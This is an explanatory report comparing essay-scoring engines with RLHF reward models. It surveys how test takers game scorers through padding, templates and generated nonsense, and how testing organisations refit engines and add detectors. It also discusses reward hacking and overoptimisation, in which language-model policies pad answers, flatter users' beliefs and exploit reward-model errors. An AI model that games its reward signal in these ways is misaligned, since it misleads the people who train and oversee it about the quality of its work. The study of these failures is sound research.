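# Retraining Essay Scorers on Gamed Responses Compared with Iterated Reward Modelling

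## How essay scorers and reward models are trained, and why gaming breaks them

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to mark written work. The idea dates from the 1960s, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL and the GRE, has used its e-rater program since 1999. School systems now use such programs at scale. In spring 2024, software alone scored roughly 72% of about 9.7 million responses on Texas's reading and writing tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Engineers fit such a program, called a scoring engine, to essays that people have already marked, and it predicts the score a human rater would give a new essay.

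Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a similar tool to train them. They first fit a reward model to human preferences so that it can give any response a numerical score, then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

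Essay scorers and reward models both imitate human judgement, and both have to score text written to get a high score. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A test taker might use a template, a memorised text with gaps for words from the question. A policy might pad its answers or agree with whatever the user believes. Testing organisations respond by refitting their scoring engines and adding detectors, which are separate models or rules that flag gamed responses and override or reroute the engine's score. Model developers collect new human judgements of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them, a process called iterated RLHF. The question throughout this report is whether either kind of repair stops gaming or only leads to new exploits.

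### Building a scoring engine

To build an essay scorer, human raters first mark a sample of essays against a rubric. In *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*, Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012) describe how this is done at Pearson, which makes the Intelligent Essay Assessor. They want two raters for every training essay, a further score where the two differ by more than a point, and at least 10 to 20 essays at each score point. They set a minimum of 200 to 300 essays per question for classroom use, but prefer about 500 for an exam that decides whether someone graduates.

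Software then turns each essay into numbers. No engine measures diction or fluency directly. Ellis Page, who built the first essay scorer, and his co-author Nancy Petersen called such intrinsic qualities "trins" and the measurable stand-ins for them "proxes". Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, list ten of these stand-ins, or features: rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style; organisation; development; vocabulary level; word length; and two measures of how closely the essay's words match those of essays at each score level. The score is a weighted average:

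score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is a feature value, measured in standard deviations from the average essay, and each w is that feature's weight. The constants a and b put the result on the rubric's scale. Engineers usually fit the weights by regression, which minimises the squared gap between predicted and human scores. E-rater V.2 also lets experts set them by hand.

The organisation feature measures how far an essay falls short of a fixed plan with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. The development feature is the average length of those parts. These two features generally carried the largest weights, while the two vocabulary-matching features together carried about 15% of the weight. An essay with all these parts, each of them long, therefore has a large scoring advantage regardless of what it claims.

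A neural network takes the text itself as input, instead of a hand-made list of features, and adjusts its internal weights until its output matches the human scores. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (Ludwig, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older "bag-of-words" scorer that reduces words to their stems and ignores their order. Hand-made features are still useful, however. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) reports that a simple feature-based method achieved state-of-the-art overall results when scoring answers to questions that were not in the training data.

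Before using an engine, its builders check it on essays they held back from the fitting. Texas uses 70% of the scored responses to fit its models, 15% to combine them and 15% for the check. On short answers, the engine may match the human score exactly at a rate no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two humans match each other. Average engine and human scores may differ by at most 0.15 standard deviations. The report also uses quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

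kappa = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here O is the share of essays with human score i and engine score j, and E is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Texas asks for at least 0.7 on its essays, and in spring 2024 every essay question was well above that.

### Building a reward model

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark one answer out of ten, so the raw material here is usually comparisons. A labeller receives a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard way to turn such choices into numbers, the Bradley-Terry formula:

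P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the reward. If two responses have equal rewards, people should prefer each one half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the prediction is that people prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred response wins). Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number.

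Reward models closely resemble essay scorers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists a squared-error objective for cases where people supply ratings instead of comparisons, which is the same regression that essay engines use. Developers also count how often a reward model picks the response people preferred in held-out pairs, much as testing organisations check essay engines against human scores.

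Then comes a step with no counterpart in the construction of an essay engine. The developers train the policy, written π, to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt and y is the policy's response to it. The first term pulls the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), measured in nats. It is zero if the policy behaves exactly as it did at the start, and a response that has become 2.7 times as likely contributes one nat. The constant β sets the price of each nat. The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to drift far from its starting point tends to find the imperfections.

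The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.5, and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the overrated response by exp(5), or about 148. A higher β shrinks that exponent, but it shrinks the exponent for real improvements in the same proportion, because the penalty does not distinguish deserved reward from undeserved reward.

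### Why agreement on ordinary texts guarantees so little

Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a scorer was trained on and the texts it now scores. It can happen without anyone trying to game the scorer. Students in one year write differently from students in another, and Foltz and colleagues warn that a mismatch between training essays and live essays can make a scoring engine less reliable. The reward models that Liu, Xu and colleagues survey also often perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the material changes.

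Gaming causes a worse version of this problem because the shift is towards texts that score highly. Any scorer's output can be written as true quality plus an error. A held-out check estimates the average size of that error on texts that people happened to write, but a test taker or policy seeking high scores does not sample from those texts at random. High scores come from high quality or from large errors in the writer's favour, so searching for them selects for both, and among texts of equal quality it selects only for error.

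A scoring engine can also have a rare flaw that doesn't show up in its test statistics. Suppose the engine overrates one type of essay by three points, and one in 10,000 ordinary essays is of that type. The largest held-out set for any essay question in the Texas report had 1,207 essays, and a sample of that size has about an 89% chance of containing no essays of that type, so the engine would probably pass. If a fifth of test takers then learn to write that type of essay, the same engine will overrate a fifth of its essays by three points.

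The flaw can also be common. Attali and Burstein cite the common finding that a scorer that only counts words agrees with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. Good writers tend to write more in the time allowed, so length predicts scores well on ordinary essays. No one would expect that to hold once test-takers were told that length determined their score. High agreement with human raters therefore doesn't show whether a scorer measures writing quality or only length, and the difference appears only when writers have a reason to pad their essays.

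*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same breakdown in language models. Early in training, high reward goes along with real quality. Stronger optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features that correlate with quality. Overoptimisation is the stage at which reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

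Texas fits a second model to predict whether the engine's score will match the human one, and sends the least certain tenth of responses to human raters. This seems to work on ordinary hard cases, since the engine agrees less well with humans on the responses picked out. But the engineers fit the confidence model on held-out ordinary responses too, so an essay built to resemble a high-scoring one may get both a wrong score and a high confidence value.

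### Missing examples, missing features and wrong labels

When a scorer overrates a gamed text, the cause may lie in any of three places, and the repairs differ.

In the simplest case, the training set contained nothing like the gamed text, so the fitted scorer could give it almost any score. The scorer's inputs contain enough information to distinguish the gamed text from a good one, and human raters would mark it correctly. Collecting such texts, having people mark them and refitting the scorer should therefore work.

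Missing features are harder to deal with. A bag-of-words scorer reduces "the evidence supports the claim, not the rumour" and "the evidence supports the rumour, not the claim" to the same word counts, so it gives them the same score whatever its weights. Wang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a valid proof and a fabricated argument, which a flawed scorer may put in the same class and give the same reward. Some omissions are deliberate. ETS describes e-rater as suitable for tasks scored on writing quality rather than the correctness of the claims, so an invented statistic does not lower an essay's score.

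If an engine cannot tell gamed essays from good ones, more data only moves its scores for both toward their average. Suppose good essays worth 5 and gamed essays worth 2 look identical to the engine, and 20% of that group are gamed. With unlimited data, squared-error regression gives every essay in the group the average score of 4.4, which is 2.4 points too high for the gamed essays and 0.6 too low for the good ones. Fixing this requires a new measurement, which could come from an added feature, a larger network or a detector that compares essays with one another.

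Labels are wrong when the text fools the human raters. Attali and Burstein pass on a warning from earlier researchers that raters, especially essay raters, are highly fallible, and that refining an engine against their scores could make it worse than it need be. Random mistakes average out as labels accumulate, but a shared bias, such as one towards a confident tone, does not. If labellers prefer the worse of two responses 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit converges on a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in favour of the worse response. More labels of the same kind only make that estimate more precise.

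More data of the usual kind fixes only missing examples. One exploit can involve two or all three of these causes, but experiments can separate them. Researchers can have careful raters with plenty of time mark the gamed texts, then compare those marks with the routine ones. A large difference is evidence that the routine labels are wrong. If the two sets of marks are close, researchers can refit the scorer on the gamed texts with their routine marks and test it on new texts of the same type. If the scorer still overrates such texts, or now marks down honest essays that resemble them, it probably lacks a necessary feature.

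### When an arms race has ended

An arms race here means that each update to the scorer is followed by a new exploit, with no lasting fall in the scores that gamed responses get. It has ended when gamed responses no longer score higher than good work and this stays true without further updates.

Gaming is more effective than improving the response if it gains more score for the same effort. Suppose two students of equal ability have a month to prepare, and one memorises a template while the other practises writing. If the first gains more marks, gaming is more effective. For a policy, the comparison is whether the next increment of reward is easier to gain by exploiting a scoring error or by producing a better response.

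The standard does not require a flawless scorer. An engine can meet it while overrating certain odd essays indefinitely, provided that producing them takes at least as much effort as writing well. But the repair must last. A detector that eliminates one template fails if the next template raises scores just as much, and so does a program that keeps gaming from being worthwhile only by releasing a patch every few months. A scorer's performance on exploits its makers already know about cannot show whether it meets the standard. That depends on how much test takers, or the policy, gain from gaming after they have had time to adapt to the repair.

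## How coaching changes the essays a scorer sees

Test takers adapt to a scoring engine by trial and error. Someone guesses what the engine rewards, writes that way in the test and waits for the score. If the score is good, other people in a classroom or an online forum copy the essay's form. Coaches speed this up because they hear the results of many students and can drop whatever seems to fail.

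The pace of this change depends on how soon scores come back. PTE Academic, Pearson's English test for students and migrants, usually returns results within about 48 hours and allows up to 12 sittings in any 12 months, according to the *PTE retake guide* from Prepex, a test-preparation company. People can also practise on a scoring engine without sitting the test. ETS has sold practice GRE essays with e-rater scores through a website called Score It Now. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, written by a TOEFL teacher at TOEFL Resources, says that ETS licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese preparation site that gives students cheap access. On a service like that, a student can submit an essay, change one sentence and resubmit it to see how the score changes.

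This is still slow compared with training a policy, which gets a score for every response it writes. A PTE candidate can get at most about a dozen official scores a year, and each depends partly on the question and on luck. Coaches and forums are useful largely because they pool results that no single test taker could collect.

For *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, Kim (2021) interviewed four Korean students, who said paid coaching at private cram schools was common. One praised a tutor nicknamed "the Writing sniper", whose templates were famous for "mesmerizing" ETS's raters (quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style*). The University of Hawaii's *Ph.D. Student Jieun Kim* describes a study of TOEFL preparation lectures in which teachers encouraged students to memorise templates and make up examples.

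Pearson provides better evidence that these forms spread. The company built its collection of essay templates by comparing large numbers of real responses and extracting the passages they shared. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports that every template in the collection could be traced to a preparation website or a test takers' forum.

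### The main forms of gaming

The crudest form is padding. In *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, FairTest, an American group critical of standardised tests, describes a Virginia student who filled eight paragraphs with the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked." His school's ETS scoring program gave him a 4, its top score. His mother then pasted in the opening of a Stephen King story, which got a 3. When she pasted it in twice, it got a 4. These are anecdotes about an early program, but they are consistent with the large weight that e-rater gives to the length of an essay's parts. According to Perelman's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), length is the strongest single stand-in for quality in most engines. Walsh and Ivan (2026) report that many scoring systems remain susceptible to irrelevant features, chiefly length, whatever their architecture.

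Copying the question is almost as easy. Asked whether a town should close its museum to save money, a student might write, "The question of whether a town should close its museum to save money is an important question for any town with a museum." The sentence adds length and contains words that also appear in good essays on the topic.

Rare vocabulary targets the features for word length and word frequency. "Many people use phones" becomes "a plethora of individuals utilise telephonic apparatus".

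Shell sentences are generic statements that fit nearly any essay of a given type, such as "Although the argument seems convincing at first, it rests on several assumptions that require closer examination." A coach has usually checked their grammar, so they give a weak writer a few error-free lines.

A fill-in template also supplies the plan of the essay. Hughes and Clesham reproduce one that opens with "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology TOPIC have become", where TOPIC marks a gap. TOEFL Resources describes a lighter version, in which the student memorises "To begin with, ____ can improve our overall physical condition", fills the gap, and adds a memorised sentence about the importance of health. The teacher estimates that doing this in two body paragraphs puts 15 or 20% of the essay into perfect English. That seems about right, because the two sentences total roughly 32 words,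 and two such pairs would make up 16 to 18% of an essay of 350 to 400 words.

Finally, a computer can generate the whole text. The best-known program for this is BABEL, which Perelman built with three undergraduates and describes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020). A typical clause from BABEL is "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction".

### Why templates beat whole memorised essays

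A memorised essay is useful only if its question comes up. According to ETS, between September 2006 and September 2007 GRE test takers wrote on 113 "issue" questions, which ask for an opinion on a general topic, and 139 "argument" questions, which ask for a critique of a short piece of reasoning. Someone who had memorised ten issue essays would have had about a 9% chance of getting one of those questions, if all were equally likely. Covering all 113 at 400 words each would have meant memorising about 45,000 words. The GRE gives off-topic essays a 0, however well written, and Pearson's engine has long had rules that do the same.

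A template avoids both problems. The TOEFL teacher estimates that five or six fill-in topic sentences, on subjects such as health, careers and creativity, cover most questions, and the inserted words make the result look relevant. A larger question pool makes whole essays much less useful but hardly affects templates.

Pearson's data fit this. Its researchers checked whether test takers were memorising answers to particular questions, which would have suggested that the questions had leaked. They found the same templates across many questions, which test takers had put varying effort into adapting. This shows that PTE test takers now generally memorise material they can use for any question, though it doesn't document the switch from essays to templates.

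Templates are also hard to spot one essay at a time. Perelman cites a 1983 report about placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. They noticed the pattern because they had the whole batch in front of them. An engine that scores each essay separately can't compare it with the others, so a templated essay just appears well connected.

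### What experts and programs have shown to be possible

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people who knew about writing to fool e-rater. Twenty-seven took part, including linguistics professors, students and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, the researchers asked them to write one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was trying to do, marked the essays from 1 to 6.

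The writers were much better at pushing scores up than down. Of the 63 essays they submitted, they expected e-rater to overrate 30, and it overrated 26 of them. They expected it to underrate 24, and were right about only 10. Of the 26 overrated essays, 20 were overrated by at least one point, and three by three points or more. The most effective tactic was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, or to repeat a paragraph with a reworded first sentence and a few substituted words. Essays with rambling and faulty logic also received inflated scores if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement from NCTE, an American association of English teachers, reports that some essays got a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from people. These essays reused key phrases from the question and simply agreed with it, when the task was to analyse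 it.

The 26 out of 30 probably flatters the tricks a little. Half a point was enough to count as a success. Other ETS research from the period found that e-rater tended to bunch its scores in the middle of the scale, so it would have overrated many bad essays even if they contained no tricks. Bunching is a poor explanation for gaps of three points, though, and the study does establish that informed people could produce such gaps on purpose. (ETS later added flags for repetition, so the winning tricks of 2001 may not work today.)

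A cleaner way to measure a trick is to apply it to an existing essay and compare the scores before and after. The writer and the argument stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the trick. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019) is an ETS patent on this procedure. *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014) tested replacing shorter words with longer, less common ones and found a modest gain. Perelman objects, fairly, that the study changed only 5% of the words, or ten in a 200-word essay. If the relevant features are averages over all the words, replacing 30% of them could add several times as much, until the engine caps the feature or some other check limits the gain.

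BABEL tests the other extreme, an essay with all the right surface features and no meaning. Perelman and the students based it largely on the published description of e-rater and built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. Given one to three keywords, it writes about 500 words of nonsense. For longer essays, they generated two texts from the same keywords and shuffled the paragraphs together. BABEL's essays got high scores from all four engines they could access, including e-rater and a classroom version of IntelliMetric, a commercial rival.

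Perelman submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays to Score It Now, and each pair had one issue essay and one argument essay. Scores ranged from 4 to 6, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the engine's limit of 1,000.

That shows that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless text, but not that a student could get top marks on the GRE this way. Score It Now gave the engine's score, whereas the real test also has a human reader, who would presumably notice. ETS later built a flag to catch BABEL essays, and *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes it. Perelman himself says that no student could use BABEL in an exam, and calls the flag a solution to a problem that does not exist. He worries about students who memorise rare words and inflate their prose. They would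 have a harder time than the program did, because a GRE essay has a 30-minute limit, and writing 950 words in that time means typing about 32 words a minute without stopping to think.

### What test takers do

Evidence from real tests is less dramatic. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) used a program to detect shell language in more than 200,000 GRE essays. They compared its output with the judgement of two scoring experts and concluded that it worked well. They then used it to pick essays for rescoring and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original marks. The rescored essays did get lower marks than before, but the researchers attributed this to general leniency in the original scoring.

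This is more reassuring about human raters than about scoring engines. Under the GRE procedure that ETS adopted after its trials, the final mark came from human ratings alone. E-rater only checked the human score, and a second human rated the essay if the two differed by more than half a point. Human raters also seem able to look past shell text. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), as excerpted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, reports that raters found shell text and copied question text prevalent in GRE essays from China. ETS trains its raters to treat shell text neutrally and look for original ideas around it. E-rater had no such training, and Ramineni and Williamson write that it "may be overscoring essays with the heavy presence of shell text".

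In an ETS analysis of more than 750,000 GRE essays, e-rater scored issue essays from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that the cause might be coaching schools, which have students memorise long passages that are grammatical and well organised but slightly off topic. Perelman's alternative explanation is that e-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the", which are common among Mandarin speakers, so it may overrate even essays with no memorised text. Both explanations could be true, and the score gap alone cannot distinguish between them. Rescoring a sample of these essays with the memorised sentences removed would help to separate the two effects.

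How much a test taker gains also depends on how the testing organisation uses the engine's score. The TOEFL procedure quoted by TOEFL Resources averaged e-rater's score with a human one, and required a second human score only if the two scores differed by at least 1.5 points on a five-point scale. An essay that e-rater overrated by one point would have gained half a point without triggering a check.

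Pearson funded *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices* (Knoch, Huisman and colleagues, 2020), which studied people who had taken PTE Academic more than once. These people changed how they prepared over time to try to improve their scores, according to the summary in *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (2025). Knoch and colleagues argued that Australia's demanding language requirements for permanent residency encourage learners to "adopt whatever strategy they perceive to be effective", whether or not it helps them learn the language.

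Repeat takers are useful to study because each has an earlier score for comparison. But they choose their own preparation, their English may improve between sittings, and anyone who retakes a test after a bad day will tend to do better the next time. A higher score after switching to templates therefore does not show that the templates caused it. None of the studies here assigned some students to templates and others to writing practice, so they cannot show whether templates raise scores more than practice does.

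No one seems to know how common gaming is, either. Hughes and Clesham call memorised responses by far the most prevalent strategy that PTE test takers attempt, but that ranking doesn't show what share of test takers use them. Wray and Pegg (2009), in *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores*, devised a way to separate text that probably reflects a candidate's own English from text that may come from memory, and applied it to 233 scripts from IELTS, another English test. But a method like this finds only potentially memorised text. Gaming is hard to count partly because there is no sharp line between gamed and genuine essays. An argumentative essay with no stock phrases would be worse organised, and Hughes and Clesham say that even expert raters struggle with essays that mix template phrases and a real answer. Some templates may also go uncounted because, according to TOEFL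 Resources, wealthy students pay teachers to write material that nobody else uses.

Templates are easy to find, but their availability is weak evidence of how people use them. Magoosh, a test preparation company, offers a free TOEFL writing skeleton that "works on any prompt", along with a method for moving from the ready-made phrases to independent writing, so some people who download it will be learning to write.

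### Tricks that gain nothing

Some popular advice rests on false beliefs about the scoring engine. Hughes and Clesham list examples from PTE Academic's speaking tasks. Coaches have told test takers to repeat only part of a sentence, on the theory that a full answer is unnecessary and creates more chances for error. Others have advised filling every second with irrelevant talk, imitating a British accent, or speaking like a robot. One popular template for describing a picture has the speaker list colours and numbers, which some people choose before seeing the picture. Hughes and Clesham call the resulting answer "not particularly sophisticated or high scoring". Pearson has an interest in saying so, but the descriptions of the tricks make the claim easy to believe.

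The students may also be mistaken in believing that templates "mesmerise" human raters, if TOEFL raters have the same training as the GRE raters who said they were neutral towards shell text. Templates could still raise scores by influencing the engine rather than the human raters.

Useless tricks can survive because test scores vary by chance and people take tests repeatedly. Suppose a trick has no effect, and each person who uses it has a 20% chance of reaching the score they need at each sitting. Out of 1,000 users, about 200 will succeed the first time, and about 670 will have succeeded within five sittings. If those who succeed are more likely to post about the trick, a forum will fill up with sincere recommendations for it. Pearson's engine then has to score a growing number of people putting on British accents, even though the accent doesn't raise their scores.

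## How testing organisations update a scoring engine

When a testing organisation finds that its engine overrates a certain kind of essay, it can fix the problem in three main ways. It can have people mark new essays, including some of the overrated kind, and retrain the engine on their scores. It can leave the engine unchanged and add a detector for such essays, which works from the essay itself or from the engine's measurements of it. Or it can send doubtful essays to human raters, whose scores replace the engine's.

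Re-fitting can only use what the engine measures, and it copies any mistakes in the new marks. A detector catches only what its makers built it to catch, and it sometimes flags honest writers. Human raters cost money for every essay they read, and they can correct only those essays. Organisations combine these repairs, often using a detector to choose which essays the raters see.

Documents from Texas and ETS describe flags and the routing of essays to human scorers in some detail, but contain very little about re-fitting an engine on gamed essays. Texas does re-fit its engine, but for another reason.

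### What re-fitting does to a simple engine

Imagine an engine that measures only length. Its builders fit it to three honest essays of 100, 300 and 500 words, which deserve 2, 4 and 6. The formula

score = 1 + length / 100

gets all three right. Then a test taker pads a weak essay to 500 words. It deserves a 2 and gets a 6. The builders add it to the training set with its correct mark and fit the line again by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. The new formula is approximately

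score = 1.9 + length / 220

| Essay | Deserved score | Original engine | Re-fitted engine | Re-fitted with a repetition feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, honest | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 300 words, honest | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 500 words, honest | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 500 words, padded | 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 2 |

The padded essay still gets 2.2 points too many, and the honest 500-word essay has lost 1.8 points. The honest 300-word essay also loses 0.7, although it is much shorter than the padded one, because lowering a straight line at 500 words also lowers it at 300.

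A student who pads 100 words out to 500 now gains 1.8 points instead of 4. But a student who learns to write 500 good words gains the same 1.8, so padding still raises a score as much as good writing does. Adding more padded essays to the training set makes this worse. With six, the best-fitting line is flat and every essay gets about 2.7, so neither padding nor writing well raises the score.

The last column of the table adds a second measurement, which is 1 if the essay mostly repeats itself and 0 if it doesn't. Least squares now gives

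score = 1 + length / 100 − 4 × repetition

and all four scores are correct. The new feature separates the essays, and the padded example only determines the size of the penalty. This works until someone pads an essay with fresh but empty sentences. That essay has a repetition value of 0, so it gets a 6.

Real engines measure more than length. If padding makes an essay longer without changing its vocabulary or grammar measurements, refitting the engine can shift some weight from length to those features. How much this helps depends on whether the trick is detectable in the features the engine already measures.

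### Why Texas re-fits its engine

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the scoring routine for STAAR, the state's school tests. Committees of teachers choose sample answers that exemplify each score, and human raters train on them. Engineers fit the engine to responses from field tests, which try out new questions and don't count towards anyone's result. In the real test, the engine scores every response, and at least 25% also go to human raters.

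Cambium Assessment, which runs the engine, fitted it to field-test responses from 2022 and 2023, but used that version only provisionally in spring 2024. The tests ran from 7 to 19 April. A few days after they closed, Cambium refitted every model on a random sample of the new responses that human raters had already scored, then rescored everyone with the new models. The Texas Education Agency explains that scores should reflect how students were writing and how raters were scoring in that round of tests, and doesn't give gaming as a reason.

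Texas prefers the re-fitted models even where the provisional ones performed well, so poor agreement with human raters did not trigger the re-fit either. On the held-out sample for one grade 10 short-answer question, the re-fitted engine matched the human score 7.1 percentage points less often than two humans matched each other, which exceeded the state's limit of 5.25. The agency describes the result as close to the threshold and mentions no further re-fit. On the full random sample, the gap was 4.6 points, within the limit.

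An annual re-fit could still reduce gaming as a side effect if enough gamed essays entered the sample with low marks, but this is unlikely for a rare trick. Cambium had 50,209 essays across eight questions, and the question with the fewest had 2,515. If 1% of the essays on that question followed a template, the sample would contain about 25 of them, and about 18 would be in the 70% that Cambium used for fitting.

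The way Cambium chose the sample probably reduced that number further. Before fitting, it removed every response that a human rater had given a code instead of a score, such as "off topic" or "lacks any original writing". The sample also consisted mainly of responses on which two raters had agreed. If raters disagree more often about gamed essays than about ordinary ones, gamed essays will be scarcer in the training data than in the test. These exclusions make sense for predicting ordinary scores, but they also remove many of the examples that could train an engine to give gamed essays lower scores.

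### Flags and human raters in Texas

Texas relies more on what it calls condition codes. The engine can assign nine of them, and in spring 2024 responses given any of six received an automatic zero without being read by a person. These six covered blank responses, refusals such as "I don't know", responses mainly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, repeated text, and text copied from the question or reading passage.

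The rules on repetition and copying target two tricks that have worked on other engines. The repetition rule caught almost no essays, while the copying rule caught about 126,000 of 3.2 million (3.9%). Many of the students who copied were probably struggling rather than trying to game the engine, since the rate was highest in grades 3 and 4.

The copying rule applies when 80% of an essay exactly matches the source material. A student who copies 70% and writes the rest avoids the rule, and the engine then gives the student credit for the copied passage's grammar. A student who quotes too heavily in good faith may get a zero. Schools can ask for a human to rescore a response, and Texas waives the fee if the score changes. This gives some protection against scores that are too low, but nobody is likely to pay for rescoring when a score is too high.

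The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter to school districts, describes a more lenient procedure in which human raters read responses with repeated or copied text. Either the state changed the rule before the spring tests or the letter gives a simplified version of it.

The other three codes do send a response to human raters. One picks out responses full of words that never appeared in the engine's training data, and raters gave nearly all of these a zero. Another picks out essays with unusual scores. Cambium fits two separate models for each essay question, and if their scores are more than a point apart, an expert rater decides. This check could catch a trick that raises only one model's score, but not one that raises both by similar amounts. The code flagged about 29,700 essays, just under 1% of the total. Depending on the grade,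 experts gave between 8% and 48% of them a zero for ideas, so many of the flagged essays were legitimate but hard for the models to score.

The remaining code comes from a statistical model, which Cambium fits to responses that human raters have marked as off topic or otherwise unscorable. For many questions Cambium never built this model, because the sample contained too few such responses. Any detector that learns from examples likewise needs many cases of a new trick before it can detect it, and by then many test takers have already benefited.

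Texas also sends raters the responses that its confidence model flags as low-confidence. Either the provisional or the re-fitted engine could trigger this, and together they flagged 16.5% of essays. On the grade 10 essay, kappa for spelling and grammar was 0.82 in the random sample and 0.38 among the low-confidence responses. But human raters also matched each other about 12 percentage points less often on low-confidence essays, and the agency says such responses often lie on the border between two scores.

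Only the random check, which sent about 9% of essays to human raters, could catch an essay that the engine confidently overrated and that triggered no other rule. Such an essay had about a 91% chance of keeping its inflated score.

The state can also use the random sample to detect that a trick has spread, but its limits are too loose to give much warning. Suppose 1% of students use a trick that earns them three undeserved points on the six-point scale for ideas. The average score rises by 0.03 points, or about 0.015 standard deviations, since the standard deviation on this scale is about 2 points in most grades. The state's limit is 0.15 standard deviations. If the engine were otherwise accurate on average, about 10% of students would have to use the trick before the average breached the limit. Someone who read the largest disagreements between engine and rater one by one might notice the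 trick much sooner.

### ETS's flag for BABEL essays

ETS attaches flags called advisories to e-rater. Perelman's summary of earlier ETS research lists flags for excessive repetition, off-topic writing, restating the question, unusual length, and structures that e-rater cannot parse. On high-stakes tests, a flagged essay typically goes to a human rater. Pearson also puts checks around its engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor. According to Cahill and colleagues, these checks look for responses that differ sharply from the rest and can be set more strictly for high-stakes tests than for classroom work. Hughes and Clesham describe automated detection for PTE Academic.

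The best-documented advisory is the one for BABEL, a program that writes fluent nonsense. Cahill and colleagues chose 100 real questions from five writing tasks and had BABEL write at least 1,000 essays for each question, 106,239 in all. For comparison, they selected essays by real test takers on the same questions so that the two groups had similar e-rater scores. Otherwise, a detector might just have learned to separate high-scoring essays from low-scoring ones.

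They then fitted a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that classifies by vote. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the vocabulary score is above a certain value, to classify an essay. The inputs were the 12 scoring features in the version of e-rater they used. The researchers fitted the forest to 165,070 essays and tested it on another 41,260, all of which it classified correctly.

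Perfect accuracy is less surprising given that BABEL's essays all come from one program and the random split put essays on the same questions in both the training and test sets. For each feature, the researchers also measured how far the values for BABEL and honest essays overlapped, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for no overlap. For vocabulary sophistication it was 1.00 on all five tasks, so a single cut-off on that feature would have separated nearly all the BABEL essays from the honest ones.

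E-rater's features contained enough information to identify BABEL's essays, but its formula gave them high scores because it adds up weighted features. If rarer words raise the score, still rarer words raise it further, and no setting of the weights can reward a moderately rich vocabulary while penalising an absurd one. A decision tree can do this, because it can lower the score when a feature exceeds a certain value. ETS could perhaps have given the BABEL essays a score of 1 and re-fitted e-rater on them, but with a weighted sum, that would have tended to reduce the credit for rare words in honest essays too. Cahill and colleagues don't report trying it.

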